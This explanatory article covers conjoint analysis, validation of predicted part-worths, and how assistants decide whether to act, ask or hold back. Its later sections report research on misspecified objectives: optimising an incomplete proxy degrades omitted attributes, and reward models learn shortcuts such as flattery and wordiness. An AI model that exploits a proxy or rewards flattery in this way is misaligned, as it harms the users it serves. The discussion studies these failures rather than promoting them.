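| More consistent buyers (scale 0.8) | 72.7 | 81.2 |
| Less consistent buyers (scale 0.4) | 112.6 | 106.6 |

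If buyers choose consistently, two companies selling silver watches would end up in a price war, so the second company does better with gold. If buyers are less consistent, price cuts win fewer customers, and both companies can sell silver profitably. People's relative preferences for the two colours are the same in both cases. When Hauser and colleagues adjusted the scale to match the imitation purchase, the second company's best choice changed from a different colour than the first company's to the same colour.

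Petrin's estimates for the minivan show how far the effects can spread. In his model, the minivan's arrival lowered the price of a Chevrolet Celebrity station wagon by $127, or 1.5%, and raised the price of Chrysler's own LeBaron wagon by $297. Chrysler could presumably charge more for the LeBaron because some of the buyers the higher price drove away would buy a Chrysler minivan instead. Prices fell on so many other vehicles that people who didn't buy a minivan received about 43% of the total benefit to consumers in 1984.

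General Motors and Ford launched their own minivans in 1985 and 1986. Petrin estimates that these cost Chrysler $126 million in profit over four years. Minivans raised Chrysler's profits by roughly $1.3 billion over the same period. The loss to competitors was comparatively small partly because both companies built their minivans on truck platforms, and they handled less like cars. A forecaster in 1983 who assumed that competitors would quickly produce an equally good minivan would have been too pessimistic.

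### Using an old survey for a later launch

Phones and cars take years to develop, so tastes could change between the survey and the launch. To look for such changes among American car buyers, Forsythe, Gillingham and colleagues (2023), in *Driving Electric Vehicle Adoption*, repeated in 2020–21 an almost identical version of a 2012–13 survey about electric and petrol vehicles. The later survey covered 734 people interested in cars and 862 interested in SUVs, who each made 15 choices. Forsythe and colleagues found no statistically significant change in preferences, even though electric cars had become far more common.

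They then held tastes at their 2021 levels and changed only the vehicles. On average, people valued a 2013 Nissan Leaf, an electric car with a range of 75 miles, at about $12,000 less than the similar petrol Versa. They valued the 2022 Leaf, which had a range of 149 miles and fast charging, nearly as much as the Versa. The Leaf still cost $12,000 more before tax credits, so a simulation would correctly predict that it sold less well than the Versa.

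This is encouraging for a company that wants to reuse an old survey with a new list of products. But a change too small to reach statistical significance could still affect a forecast, especially if several part-worths shifted in the same direction. Both surveys were also hypothetical, so respondents could have overstated their interest in electric cars equally in each.

Forsythe and colleagues also simulated the year 2030, using expected improvements in range and price, and found that most new-car buyers would choose an electric model. The simulation assumes that every petrol vehicle has an electric counterpart and that manufacturers can meet demand at the projected prices. The journal version, *Technology advancement is driving electric vehicle adoption*, calls the result "suggestive". If half of the petrol models had no electric counterpart in 2030, electric sales could be well below the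 simulated result even if the survey had measured everyone's tastes perfectly.

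## Testing a prediction on attributes held back

The phone maker can compare its forecast with sales only after it has ordered the casings and released the phone. It can test its method sooner on an attribute whose value it has already measured. The analyst sets that measurement aside, predicts the value as if the attribute were new, and then compares the prediction with the measurement.

### Why extra choices aren't enough

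The usual test holds back choices instead of attributes. In *ConjointNet*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) fitted a neural network to roughly 70% of the answers in a dataset and used it to predict the rest. In a study of whom a self-driving car should spare, the network predicted 78.9% of the held-back answers correctly, compared with 71.9% for an ordinary conjoint model. The dataset has more than 15 million rows, but they describe only 20 kinds of character and two other features, all of which appeared in the training data.

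A test like this can't distinguish a good guess about a recycled casing from a bad one. If both phones in a hidden question have the same casing, its part-worth cancels, so a model that estimates its value at $150 gets the same score as one that estimates it at −$150. If the casing varies in the hidden questions, it normally varies in the others too, so it is no longer an unasked attribute.

*Causal Inference in Travel Demand Modeling (and the lack thereof)* (2017) similarly argues that a proper test of a transport model needs data in which someone has changed the variable of interest, because hold-out samples only provide more data of the kind used to fit the model.

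Many studies don't run even the usual test. Parady, Ory and Walker (2020), in *The overreliance on statistical goodness-of-fit and under-reliance on model validation*, reviewed 226 transport articles published between 2014 and 2018. They found that 92% reported how well a model fitted its own data, but only 18.1% reported any measure of validation. Most of those validated the model on the same population, and only 4% of all the articles, about nine, tested it on a different one. Parady (2020), in *Basic inference and validation in discrete choice modeling*, lists three kinds of change that such a test can involve: a new time, place or way of collecting data. A new attribute isn't on the list, although a new time can bring one, as it did when BART opened.

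A good fit to the original data is a poor substitute for these tests. In *Validation of a multi-modal transit route choice model using smartcard data*, Dixit, Cats and colleagues (2024) found that a model that allowed for overlap between routes fitted the original period better but didn't clearly predict better. Predictions got much worse when the model used generic travel attributes instead of separate ones for each mode. This is discouraging for anyone estimating the value of a new option from its characteristics, because they have only generic weights to use.

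### Hiding one attribute at a time

A test for new attributes goes like this:

1. Pick a measured attribute and remove everything that reveals its value, for all its levels.
2. Run the whole method again from the start, including any tuning, and predict the missing value.
3. Compare the prediction with the measured value.
4. Put the attribute back and repeat with the next one.

If the method works from a description, the analyst has to hide everyone's answers about the attribute. If it relies on a reference group, the analyst hides only the answers of the people whose values the method will predict, because the hierarchical model needs the reference group's answers to estimate the covariances.

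Deleting an attribute's column from the data can leave some of its effect behind. Suppose phones with longer battery life also tended to have more storage in the survey. If battery life is dropped from the model, the part-worth of storage will include some of the value of battery life. Respondents who saw the battery life also had no reason to guess it, as they might have if the survey had left it out. A fairer test would give new respondents a questionnaire that never mentions battery life.

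*Measuring Negotiation Traits with Collaborative Choice Data* (2026) takes similar care with teams. It splits 289 teams into five groups and, for one group at a time, hides both the results on a task and the records of how the teams worked on it. It then fills in the missing data using only data from the other teams.

Here is an invented example with five phone attributes. The last column gives a simple baseline prediction for each attribute, which is the average value of the other four.

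| Attribute | Measured part-worth | Prediction | Mean of the other four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer battery life | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.20 |
| Water resistance | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.40 |
| Folding screen | −0.6 | 0.2 | 0.65 |
| Better camera | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.28 |
| Second SIM slot | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.48 |

The prediction errors are −0.4, 0.2, 0.8, −0.2 and 0.2. Squaring them, averaging the squares and taking the square root gives the *root-mean-square error*:

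√((0.16 + 0.04 + 0.64 + 0.04 + 0.04) / 5) = √0.184 = 0.43

With a price coefficient of −0.02, that is about $21. The same calculation for the baseline gives 0.79, so the method seems to have learned something. But it predicted that people would pay $10 more for a folding screen, when they would actually want $30 off.

The sample size here is five, the number of attributes held back. Surveying more people would make the five measured values more precise but wouldn't increase that sample. The average squared error of 0.184 has a standard error of about 0.12, so the root-mean-square error for other attributes of the same kind could easily be anywhere from 0.26 to 0.55. The method beat the baseline on four of the five attributes, but a method that was no better than the baseline would do at least that well 19% of the time. A company that has run many surveys can get a larger sample by testing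 attributes from all of them, though closely related attributes, such as five flavours of toothpaste, don't count as independent.

### What else to report

One baseline isn't enough, because the mean of the other attributes depends on an arbitrary choice of reference level. If the analyst had treated the folding screen as the reference and measured the value of an ordinary screen instead, the −0.6 would become 0.6 and the prediction would become −0.2. The method's error would still be 0.43, but the baseline's would fall from 0.79 to 0.48, removing most of the method's advantage. Guessing zero for every attribute is a useful second baseline because its error is 0.75 either way. A third is a guess by someone who knows the market, which the phone maker would probably use if it had no other method.

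For predictions about individuals, the baseline should be the average value of the hidden attribute across people. As with digital twins, the analyst should also calculate the correlation between predicted and measured values across people for each hidden attribute.

Sign errors should be reported separately, because a company deciding only whether to add a feature may care more about the sign than the size. In the example, the method gets one of the five signs wrong, the folding screen's. The baseline makes the same single error, so the signs provide no evidence that the method is better. The correlation between the predicted and measured values is 0.96, which is high but doesn't reveal the sign error.

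The analyst can also use the predicted part-worths to predict choices between phones that differ in the hidden attribute. Counting correct predictions loses information. As Parady points out, a model that gives the chosen option a probability of 34% and the other two 33% each counts as correct, just like one that gives the chosen option 90%. A score based on the probabilities would distinguish the two models.

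Intervals need checking too. Suppose the method's 90% intervals extend 0.7 either side of each prediction, and all of the five except the folding screen's contain the measured value. The chance of exactly four doing so is 33% if the method's intervals contain the measured value 90% of the time, and 36% if they do so only 70% of the time. Five attributes are too few to distinguish these cases, but 50 would probably be enough, since the expected number of misses would be five in one case and 15 in the other. The width matters as well, because intervals can pass this check and still be too wide to be useful.

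The measured values are also uncertain. If each has a standard error of 0.2, unrelated to the error in the prediction, that accounts for 0.04 of the average squared error of 0.184, leaving 0.144. The method's typical error against the true part-worths would then be √0.144, or 0.38. An interval meant to contain the *measured* value should extend 0.77 either side, compared with 0.7 for one meant to contain the true value.

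### Attributes that are too easy to predict

In the example, the folding screen changes a phone's shape and raises doubts about how long it will last, while the other four attributes make a phone do familiar things better. The method's error on those four is 0.26. An analyst who tested only attributes like the camera would report that figure and might then apply it to a recycled casing, which has more in common with the folding screen.

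It is therefore better to test every attribute, or a random selection, and report the errors by how far each attribute is from the measured ones. A list of what people will notice, like the one for BART's trains and stations, gives a rough measure of that distance. Someone should draw it up before seeing the errors, because afterwards it is tempting to call the badly predicted attributes unusual. In the example, the error is 0.26 for the four familiar attributes and 0.8 for the unfamiliar one. A single attribute is very weak evidence, but 0.8 is still a better guide to the likely error for the casing than 0.26.

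Related attributes may have to be hidden together. If a survey includes both water resistance and dust resistance, hiding only one tests whether the method can copy the value of a similar attribute. That does not show how well the method would predict the value of a recycled casing, which has no similar attribute in the survey.

### When a language model has read the answers

An attribute held back from the analyst's data may still be in a language model's training data. In *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026), researchers deliberately added test questions to training data and found that models memorised and used them. Because of this risk, Hung and colleagues treat their results on six published conjoint studies as an upper bound on how well simulated respondents perform.

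Brand and colleagues avoided the problem by running new surveys for their three withheld features. But a repeat of the test on a 2026 model couldn't safely use the same features, because the amounts people would pay for the pancake flavour and the projector are now in print. It would need another survey, preferably one that finishes after the model's training data ends and stays unpublished until the test is over.

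Answers can also leak into the predictions through the analyst's choices. *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026) recommends that the outcomes used for testing stay unavailable while researchers build the simulated people, choose prompts and tune the model. Suppose an analyst tries 20 prompts, each of which predicts the signs of five part-worths no better than coin tosses would. If the prompts' errors are unrelated, there is a 47% chance that at least one prompt gets all five right. The analyst would then pick that prompt and report a perfect score. To prevent this, someone else could hold back a few attributes until the analyst has settled on a prompt.

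A prediction may be correct for the wrong reasons. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026), which sets out eleven tests for simulated respondents, gives the example of an electricity supplier that wants people to charge their cars overnight. A simulation might match the average willingness to switch to a cheaper night tariff while confusing the effect of the price with that of having a charger at home. It would then mislead the supplier about the effect of a bigger discount. Hiding the price and the charger in turn, and predicting each one's effect separately, could expose the confusion.

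### How good is the measured value?

All these tests assume the survey's value is correct, but survey answers may not match what people do with their own money. *Hypothetical bias* is the difference between what people say they would pay and what they pay when they have to. Schmidt and Bijmolt (2020), in *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods*, combined 77 studies that had measured both for the same product. On average, people overstated what they would pay by 21%.

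Many researchers expect conjoint analysis to be more accurate than asking for a price, because choosing between products is more like shopping. Schmidt and Bijmolt found the opposite:

| Type of product | Asking for a price | Conjoint and similar methods |
|---|---|---|
| Convenience goods | 9% too high | 19% too high |
| Specialty goods, which take the most effort to choose | 28% too high | 40% too high |

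Other kinds of valuation can be much less accurate. *The criterion validity of willingness to pay methods* reviewed 159 comparisons and found that hypothetical amounts were on average 3.2 times the real ones. It examined contingent valuation, a survey method often used for public goods, whereas Schmidt and Bijmolt included only private goods and services.

The 21% figure is for whole products, so it isn't obvious how much of it applies to a single attribute. In a choice survey, a product's value is the price at which people would be equally happy with the product and with "neither". Suppose a phone has a utility of 12 before its price, "neither" has a utility of zero, and the price coefficient is −0.02, so the phone is worth $600. If people in a survey say too readily that they would buy something, the utility of "neither" might be estimated at −2.4, and the phone would seem to be worth $720.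 The casing with a part-worth of 0.98 would still be worth $49. But if the survey instead made people less sensitive to price, with a coefficient of −0.0167, the phone would also seem to be worth $720 and the casing would rise to $59. We can't tell from the meta-analysis which of these happened.

Schmidt and Bijmolt found no sign that the bias was larger for innovations after allowing for other differences between studies. Their estimate is close to zero, but its margin of error includes differences of about 10% in either direction. The innovations also had to be finished enough to sell, because researchers can't measure real payments for a product that doesn't exist. Schmidt, Steiner and colleagues note in *Hitting the bullseye* that early in development, companies can only ask people what they would hypothetically pay. This is a reason to choose attributes already on sale for a held-back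 test, because the analyst can get real payments for them.

### Making choices binding

*Incentive alignment*, which gives people a reason to answer truthfully, can improve measurements. Ding, Grewal and Liechty (2005) applied it to conjoint analysis by picking one of each person's choices at random and making it binding. Since any choice could be the one that counts, people do best by always choosing what they really want. In an experiment at a Chinese restaurant, diners chose between dinner specials, either hypothetically or knowing they would receive and pay for a meal based on their choices. The binding version better predicted what people later bought.

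This requires a real product for every option someone might choose, which is easy for dinners but hard for phones. Schmidt and Bijmolt describe a later version in which Ding needed only one real product. The researcher uses a person's choices to calculate how much that product is worth to them, then draws a price at random. If the price is no higher than the calculated value, the person has to buy the product at that price, so exaggerating in the survey could force them to overpay. The phone maker could do this with a single model that has a recycled casing, although this would check the value of the whole phone more directly than that of the casing.

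### Surveys compared with votes

Real behaviour rarely shows how much each attribute mattered, because shoppers notice things that researchers don't record. A Swiss voting procedure nearly avoided this problem. Until 2003, some municipalities decided individual immigrants' citizenship applications by secret ballot. Voters received a leaflet briefly describing each applicant, including age, education and country of origin. In *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior*, Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto (2015) used the results to estimate how each attribute changed the share of votes against an applicant. In 2014 they asked 1,979 citizens of the same municipalities to judge invented applicants described by the same attributes.

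Each respondent saw one of five survey designs. The designs described applicants in a paragraph (a vignette) or a table (a conjoint profile), and showed them singly or in pairs. One paired design required respondents to choose between the two applicants, and a separate group of students and university staff also took that version. The errors are in percentage points and cover 21 effects. The last column compares the rejection rates that the survey and the real votes imply for the actual applicants.

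| Design | Average error | Largest error | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired conjoint | 2 | 9 | 0.75 |
| Paired conjoint, forced choice | 4 | 21 | 0.58 |
| Paired vignette | 3 | 15 | 0.49 |
| Single conjoint | 5 | 19 | 0.49 |
| Single vignette | 4 | 17 | 0.44 |
| Forced choice, university sample | 7 | 28 | 0.23 |

An average error of 2 points is less impressive than it sounds, because most of the effects in the votes were small. The main exception was a penalty of 15 to 19 points for applicants from Turkey and the former Yugoslavia. If four of the 21 effects were 17 points and the rest were zero, guessing zero for everything would give an average error of 3.2 points. The single vignette, which found no clear effect of origin, did about as well as that guess. The correlations are better evidence for the paired conjoint, as is its success in reproducing the large penalty almost exactly.

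The survey was much worse at predicting the overall rejection rate. The paired conjoint implied that voters would reject 21% of the actual applicants, but they rejected 37%. In the paired conjoint, 56% of respondents accepted every applicant they saw, as did 72% in the single vignette. Some of these respondents were probably clicking through without much thought, which lowers the rejection rate and shrinks the estimated effects.

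A survey about phones could likewise be right about the relative values of attributes but wrong about how many people will buy. That would favour the first explanation for the $720 phone, in which the casing keeps its value of $49. But voters pay nothing when they vote on an immigrant, so the Swiss comparison can't show whether people understate their sensitivity to price.

Predictions from hypothetical choices can also be more accurate than predictions from past behaviour. Beaton, Chen and Meghdir (1997), in *Stated choice for transportation demand management models*, checked predictions of how commuters at one workplace would change how they travelled. Predictions from stated choices came within 1% of what the commuters did, while those from a model based on real past choices came within 10%. The test was small, covering only one workplace, but it involved the kind of change for which past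 choices are least informative.

According to *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research*, researchers had so far compared respondents simulated by language models with real behaviour only in laboratory tasks and economic games. A model that matches a survey also reproduces any differences between people's survey answers and what they do in shops. If the method in the example misses the survey's part-worths by 0.43 and the survey typically misses real ones by 0.3, the combined error is about 0.52 when the two errors are unrelated. When both are too high, they add up directly. If the survey overvalued a casing by $15 and the method overvalued it by a further $21, the prediction would be $36 too high.

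## Deciding whether to act, ask or hold back

A shopping assistant may have to order a phone with either an ordinary or a recycled casing, at the same price, for someone who has never chosen between the two. The assistant can act on its prediction of how much the person would value the recycled casing, ask them, or hold back and order the ordinary casing as the default. Asking takes up the person's time, while holding back gives up whatever the recycled casing would have been worth to them.

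### What an answer is worth

An answer has value only if it could change the choice. If the predicted part-worth μ is positive, an assistant that doesn't ask will order the recycled casing. An assistant that knew the true part-worth g would order it only when g was positive. Knowing g therefore avoids a loss whenever the owner turns out to dislike the casing. The average saving is the *expected value of perfect information*:

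E[max(g, 0)] − max(μ, 0)

Cao and Zhang's formula for how hard people think before buying contains the same expression, with a price subtracted. If g has a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, it equals

σ × (φ(z) − z × Φ(−z)), where z = |μ| / σ

Here φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z, and Φ(−z) is the share of the curve below −z.

For a buyer whose other tastes were unknown, the hierarchical model's prediction for the casing was 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.8. For a buyer known to care a lot about repairability, the prediction was 0.98, with a standard deviation of 0.64.

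| | Tastes unknown | Cares about repairability |
|---|---|---|
| z | 0.63 | 1.53 |
| Chance of disliking the casing | 27% | 6% |
| Average loss if they dislike it | $24 | $14 |
| Value of knowing g, in utility | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| Value of knowing g, in dollars | $6.48 | $0.87 |

A one-minute question is probably worth asking the first buyer but hardly worth asking the second. A different price can reverse this. If the recycled casing cost $49 more, which is exactly its predicted value to the second buyer, knowing g would be worth about $13 to them, because the assistant would otherwise be guessing.

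Real answers are less informative than perfect knowledge. If the first buyer's answer has a standard error of 0.8, σ in the formula becomes the typical distance the answer will move the estimate, 0.8² / √(0.8² + 0.8²), or 0.57. The value of asking then falls from $6.48 to $2.93, and it may be lower still if the buyer has no settled value to report.

Being able to undo a mistake also makes asking less valuable. If the first buyer could swap the casing for $5 worth of trouble, no mistake would cost more than $5, and knowing g in advance would be worth only about $1.23.

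### Assistants that weigh up a question

In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) built this rule into language-model agents. The agent assigns probabilities to the things a user might want, predicts how the user would answer each possible question, and calculates how much asking it would improve the agent's final choice on average. It asks the best question if the improvement exceeds the burden of asking, and otherwise acts. In one test, the agent saw which flights a person had picked in five earlier rounds and had to predict their choice among three new ones. Across four kinds of task and several levels of burden, the rule matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 comparisons.

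In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) extended the calculation to users who can correct the assistant after it acts. They tested a version without corrections on household cooking tasks, where simulated users had hidden preferences, such as wanting non-dairy milk. Given examples of other users' preferences, the assistant satisfied 56% to 59% of the hidden preferences. A model trained to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions.

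A separate test used ambiguous questions and allowed corrections. The paper's method was the only one that needed less help from the user overall. Ordinary reasoning models asked very few questions, and GPT-5.4-mini asked even fewer when set to reason for longer.

Real people may not correct mistakes as helpfully as simulated users do. Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, had 19 people work with a planning agent that lacked some of the facts the people knew. After the agent proposed a wrong plan, 43% of people's replies left out the fact that would have corrected it, compared with 7% of replies from an ordinary simulated user. An assistant tested only on simulated users could therefore rely too much on users to correct it.

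Tang and colleagues also tested whether agents ask about the facts that matter, by pairing facts that change the best plan with similar facts that don't. In one task, the first vehicle's 10:00 return deadline affects the best plan, but the second vehicle's 10:40 deadline doesn't. Four leading models uncovered 39% to 52% of the facts that mattered and 32% to 41% of those that didn't, so they were only slightly selective.

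The value of a question also depends on what the agent already knows. When the agent had only its original records, not knowing the first vehicle's deadline could make even the safest plan 35% worse than the best one. Once it knew all the other facts, the figure was 0.7%. An assistant should therefore recalculate the value of its remaining questions after every answer.

### When the margin of error is wrong

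All of these calculations depend on the assistant's estimate of its uncertainty. If the standard deviation for the second buyer should have been 1.28 instead of 0.64, knowing g would be worth $8.17, more than nine times the original figure. An overconfident assistant doesn't ask, so it may never discover its mistake.

The value of asking also depends on the shape of the distribution. A normal distribution with a mean of 0.98 and a standard deviation of 0.64 makes a part-worth of −5 practically impossible. Suppose, though, that there is a 1% chance the buyer is allergic to something in the recycled plastic, which would make the casing worth −5 to them, a loss of $250. That possibility alone adds $2.50 (1% of $250) to the value of asking.

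Such errors are most likely for attributes unlike any already measured. The hierarchical model's margin of 0.64 comes from people who chose between casings. If nobody has made such choices, the margin has to come from a description or a language model's guess, and there may be no similar attribute to test it on. The assistant then needs a way to recognise that it knows very little, which inverse reward design is meant to provide.

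### Treating instructions as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer, Alice, who programs a robot to reach a target quickly while keeping to dirt paths and off the grass. She writes a reward function that works well on her training map. Later the robot encounters lava, which she never considered. A robot that takes her reward function literally might drive through the lava.

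Inverse reward design treats the function Alice wrote as evidence about what she wants. It assumes that she probably chose a function that produces good behaviour *on the training map*. Let w be the weights she truly cares about and w̃ the weights she wrote down. Then

P(w̃ | w) ∝ exp(β × average true reward of the robot's paths when it follows w̃ on the training map)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", and a larger β means that Alice is better at writing reward functions. The true reward of a path is a weighted sum:

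w_dirt × (dirt cells) + w_grass × (grass cells) + w_lava × (lava cells) + …

No path on the training map crosses lava, so the likelihood doesn't depend on w_lava, just as it didn't depend on the casing's part-worth. The robot's beliefs about w_lava therefore stay at the prior, whatever weight Alice's function gives lava, if the prior treats w_lava as independent of the other weights.

To turn the likelihood into a true probability, the robot would have to consider every function Alice could have written and plan a route for each. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. One uses a random sample of functions. The other treats Alice's function as if she had demonstrated the behaviour it produces β times.

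A robot that is uncertain about lava can still walk into it. Suppose each step has a reward of −1, the short route takes 4 steps including one lava cell, and the long route takes 10. If the robot thinks the lava weight is equally likely to be −20, 0 or 20, the average weight is zero. A robot that maximises average reward therefore takes the short route, which averages −4 compared with −10 for the long route, just as it would if it were certain that lava was harmless. A cautious planner compares the worst cases, −24 for the short route and −10 for the long one, and takes the long route.

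Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested cautious planning in a simulated grid world whose training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass. On the test maps, 5% of the cells were lava. They measured how often the robot entered lava:

- When the robot had a separate indicator for lava, inverse reward design with cautious planning reliably avoided it, while the literal robot often did not.
- When lava looked like the target to one sensor and like grass to another, the cautious robot went to a target that both sensors recognised.
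- When the robot had only raw sensor readings and no indicator for lava, the results were about as good.
- When a classifier first labelled every cell as dirt, grass or target, all methods did much worse, because some lava cells were labelled as targets.

As with the last result, a shopping assistant can't be cautious about recycled plastic casings if the online catalogue lists every casing only as "plastic".

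The experiments didn't involve real designers, and the method assumes that designers make one simple kind of error. The method also needs a set of possible reward functions that includes something close to the true one.

### The price of caution

A planner that avoids everything unfamiliar will also avoid good things, such as the giant pot of gold in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example. For the buyer with a predicted casing value of 0.98, the likely range was −0.30 to 2.26. A planner that uses only the bottom of that range rejects the recycled casing, giving up an expected $49 to avoid a loss that would probably be at most $15.

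Its choice also depends on an arbitrary decision about which casing to score as zero:

| | Worst case, ordinary | Worst case, recycled | Cautious choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary casing scored as zero | 0 | −0.30 | Ordinary |
| Recycled casing scored as zero | −2.26 | 0 | Recycled |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recognised this problem. They compared several reference points and found that measuring rewards relative to the robot's typical experience in training worked best. For the shopping assistant, that would make the ordinary casing the reference point.

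*Minimax regret* avoids the problem by comparing each option with the best alternative. Ordering the recycled casing could be at most 0.30 worse than ordering the ordinary one, while ordering the ordinary casing could be 2.26 worse. The rule therefore picks the recycled casing, whichever casing is assigned a score of zero. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) uses the same measure to choose actions when the reward is uncertain and to focus questions on the parts of the reward that matter most.

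But minimax regret can lead to reckless choices if the assumed range is wrong. In the lava example, the short route could turn out 14 worse than the long one, and the long route could turn out 26 worse than the short one, so a robot following the rule crosses the lava. The mistake is to treat a bonus of 20 as being as plausible as a penalty of 20. Holding back makes most sense when the possible loss is much larger than the possible gain and nobody can undo the loss, which is rarely true of a disappointing phone casing.

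Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected follow-up questions to the designer to be essential. In *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), Mindermann, Shah and colleagues added them by asking the designer to compare reward functions, choosing the comparisons that would reveal the most. Their method did substantially better in new environments than the original. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) instead has the designer write a separate reward function for each of several environments, then combines them. Neither approach can reveal a weight for lava unless lava affects at least one comparison or environment.

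### Optimising for an incomplete list

In the examples so far, the robot or assistant has met an unfamiliar feature by accident. A system that optimises hard can also create unfamiliar situations by sacrificing whatever its objective leaves out. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves conditions under which this must lead to a bad outcome.

In an invented example, a phone's value to the buyer is the sum of two scores, one for battery life and one for casing strength. Neither score can be negative, and because space inside the phone is limited, their squares can't add up to more than 100. A design program starts with both scores at 6 and maximises battery life alone.

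| Battery life | Strength | Value to the buyer |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 12 |
| 8 | 6 | 14 |
| 9 | 4.4 | 13.4 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 |

At first the program improves the battery by using spare space, and the buyer gains. Once that space runs out, it can only improve the battery by weakening the casing, and the buyer ends up worse off than at the start.

In the general model, people care about L attributes, but the system's objective, the *proxy*, includes only some of them. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum. Their main theorem is that, for any level of utility, however low, optimising any fixed proxy eventually reduces people's utility to that level or below, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough.

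The theorem relies on several assumptions, and a shopping assistant breaks some of them:

- *The system optimises completely.* An assistant choosing among 20 phones in a shop can't keep trading strength for battery life. A program that designs phones comes closer.
- *Attributes compete for limited resources.* If making the casing weaker left no more room for the battery, the program would have no reason to weaken it.
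- *Omitted attributes can fall very low.* A legal minimum for strength would limit the damage.
- *Extreme trade-offs eventually stop being worthwhile.* Technically, the set of feasible states with at least a given utility must be compact, which means closed and bounded. If one point of battery life always cost one point of strength, and both were worth the same, the program could trade them forever without making the buyer worse off.

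The theorem also doesn't show how soon the harm begins. In the example, stopping at a battery score of 8 would have been nearly ideal.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies. One is to keep every omitted attribute at its current level, so that any gain on the proxy is a real gain. In the example, the program would stop at 8 and 6, for a value of 14, close to the best possible value of about 14.1. This is a mathematical version of holding back, but it is hard to apply when nobody has a complete list of the omitted attributes.

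The other remedy is for people to update the proxy regularly to include the attributes that currently matter most to them. This guarantees improvement if the system changes things slowly enough between updates and doesn't sacrifice omitted attributes without any gain in return. In theory, combining the two remedies leads to the best possible state, but it requires both sets of assumptions.

### What reward models do with unfamiliar features

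Reward models trained on people's comparisons don't usually record which features those comparisons covered. They score every response, even when the preference data contain little or no information about the features that distinguish it from others.

Some of the missing information comes from the language model that developers start with. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, compared ten leading reward models built on two families of language model, Llama and Gemma. For questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", reward models built on Llama gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success", while those built on Gemma gave relatively high scores to words about relationships, such as "love". The difference remained when the researchers trained reward models from both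 families on identical preference data, and it was surprisingly durable as they varied the amount of data. The original language model acts much like a prior, which the preference data only partly override.

A reward model can also credit one feature with the value of another. If the better responses in the training data tend to be longer, the model may learn to reward length, much as the price coefficient absorbed the value of durability. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025) lists wordiness, flattery and tone among such shortcuts. These shortcuts fail when the features stop occurring together. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) reduced the problem by also collecting people's reasons for their choices, such as "avoids collisions". This made reward models up to 1.5 times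 as accurate when conditions changed.

Training data sometimes barely vary in an attribute that matters. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, found that three advanced reward models for robots overvalued unsafe or careless behaviour that people would penalise. They blame training data made up mainly of successes. If nearly every recorded robot handles a knife safely, comparing the recordings reveals little about how much safety matters. Adding even a modest amount of data on bad behaviour helped.

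### Noticing that a feature is missing

An assistant can't ask about a feature it hasn't noticed, but behaviour that the known features don't explain can be a sign that one is missing. In *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022), a robot estimates how well its existing features account for a person's correction. If the fit is below a set threshold, it asks the person to teach it a new feature. Bobu and Tomlin (2020), in *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, describe how the person does this by guiding the robot from situations where the feature is strong to ones where it is weak. To teach distance from a laptop, for example, the person could start with the robot's arm above the laptop and move it away.

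The shopping assistant could use a similar test. If its model gives the owner a 95% chance of accepting each recommended phone, three rejections in a row should happen only about once in 8,000. After three rejections, the assistant would do better to ask what is wrong with the phones than to keep adjusting the weights on storage and price. But it gets this warning only after the owner has objected.

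In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker and colleagues look for gaps in a person's demonstrations before the robot acts. If the person pays attention to a feature, its value should be similar in all their demonstrations, so large variation suggests that they neglected it or didn't care. A language model first removes features irrelevant to the task. The robot then names the uncertain feature and asks for new demonstrations. In a study with 12 people, naming the feature improved the learned reward, while asking for more demonstrations without naming it made the reward slightly worse. Checking for variation alone would miss a casing that was the same on every phone, because a lack of variation looks like careful attention. The assistant should therefore also check which features have never varied.

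Their follow-up, *Asking Smarter Questions*, replaces demonstrations with choices between two movements. The robot discards what it had inferred about the neglected features and starts again from a flat prior, so its questions concentrate on them. After five questions in simulation, the learned rewards were 13% better on average than those from the standard method. But if the robot wrongly decides that someone neglected a feature, it throws away good information and has to ask for it again.

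Merker and colleagues also tried telling people to consider only the uncertain feature when they answered. This helped at first, but in simulations with a single neglected feature, performance declined as the questions continued, because the robot was learning about that feature without learning how to balance it against the others. For the same reason, "Would you pay $15 more for a recycled casing?" is a better question for a shopping assistant than "Do you like recycled casings?", since the answer shows whether the shopper values the casing at $15 or more.
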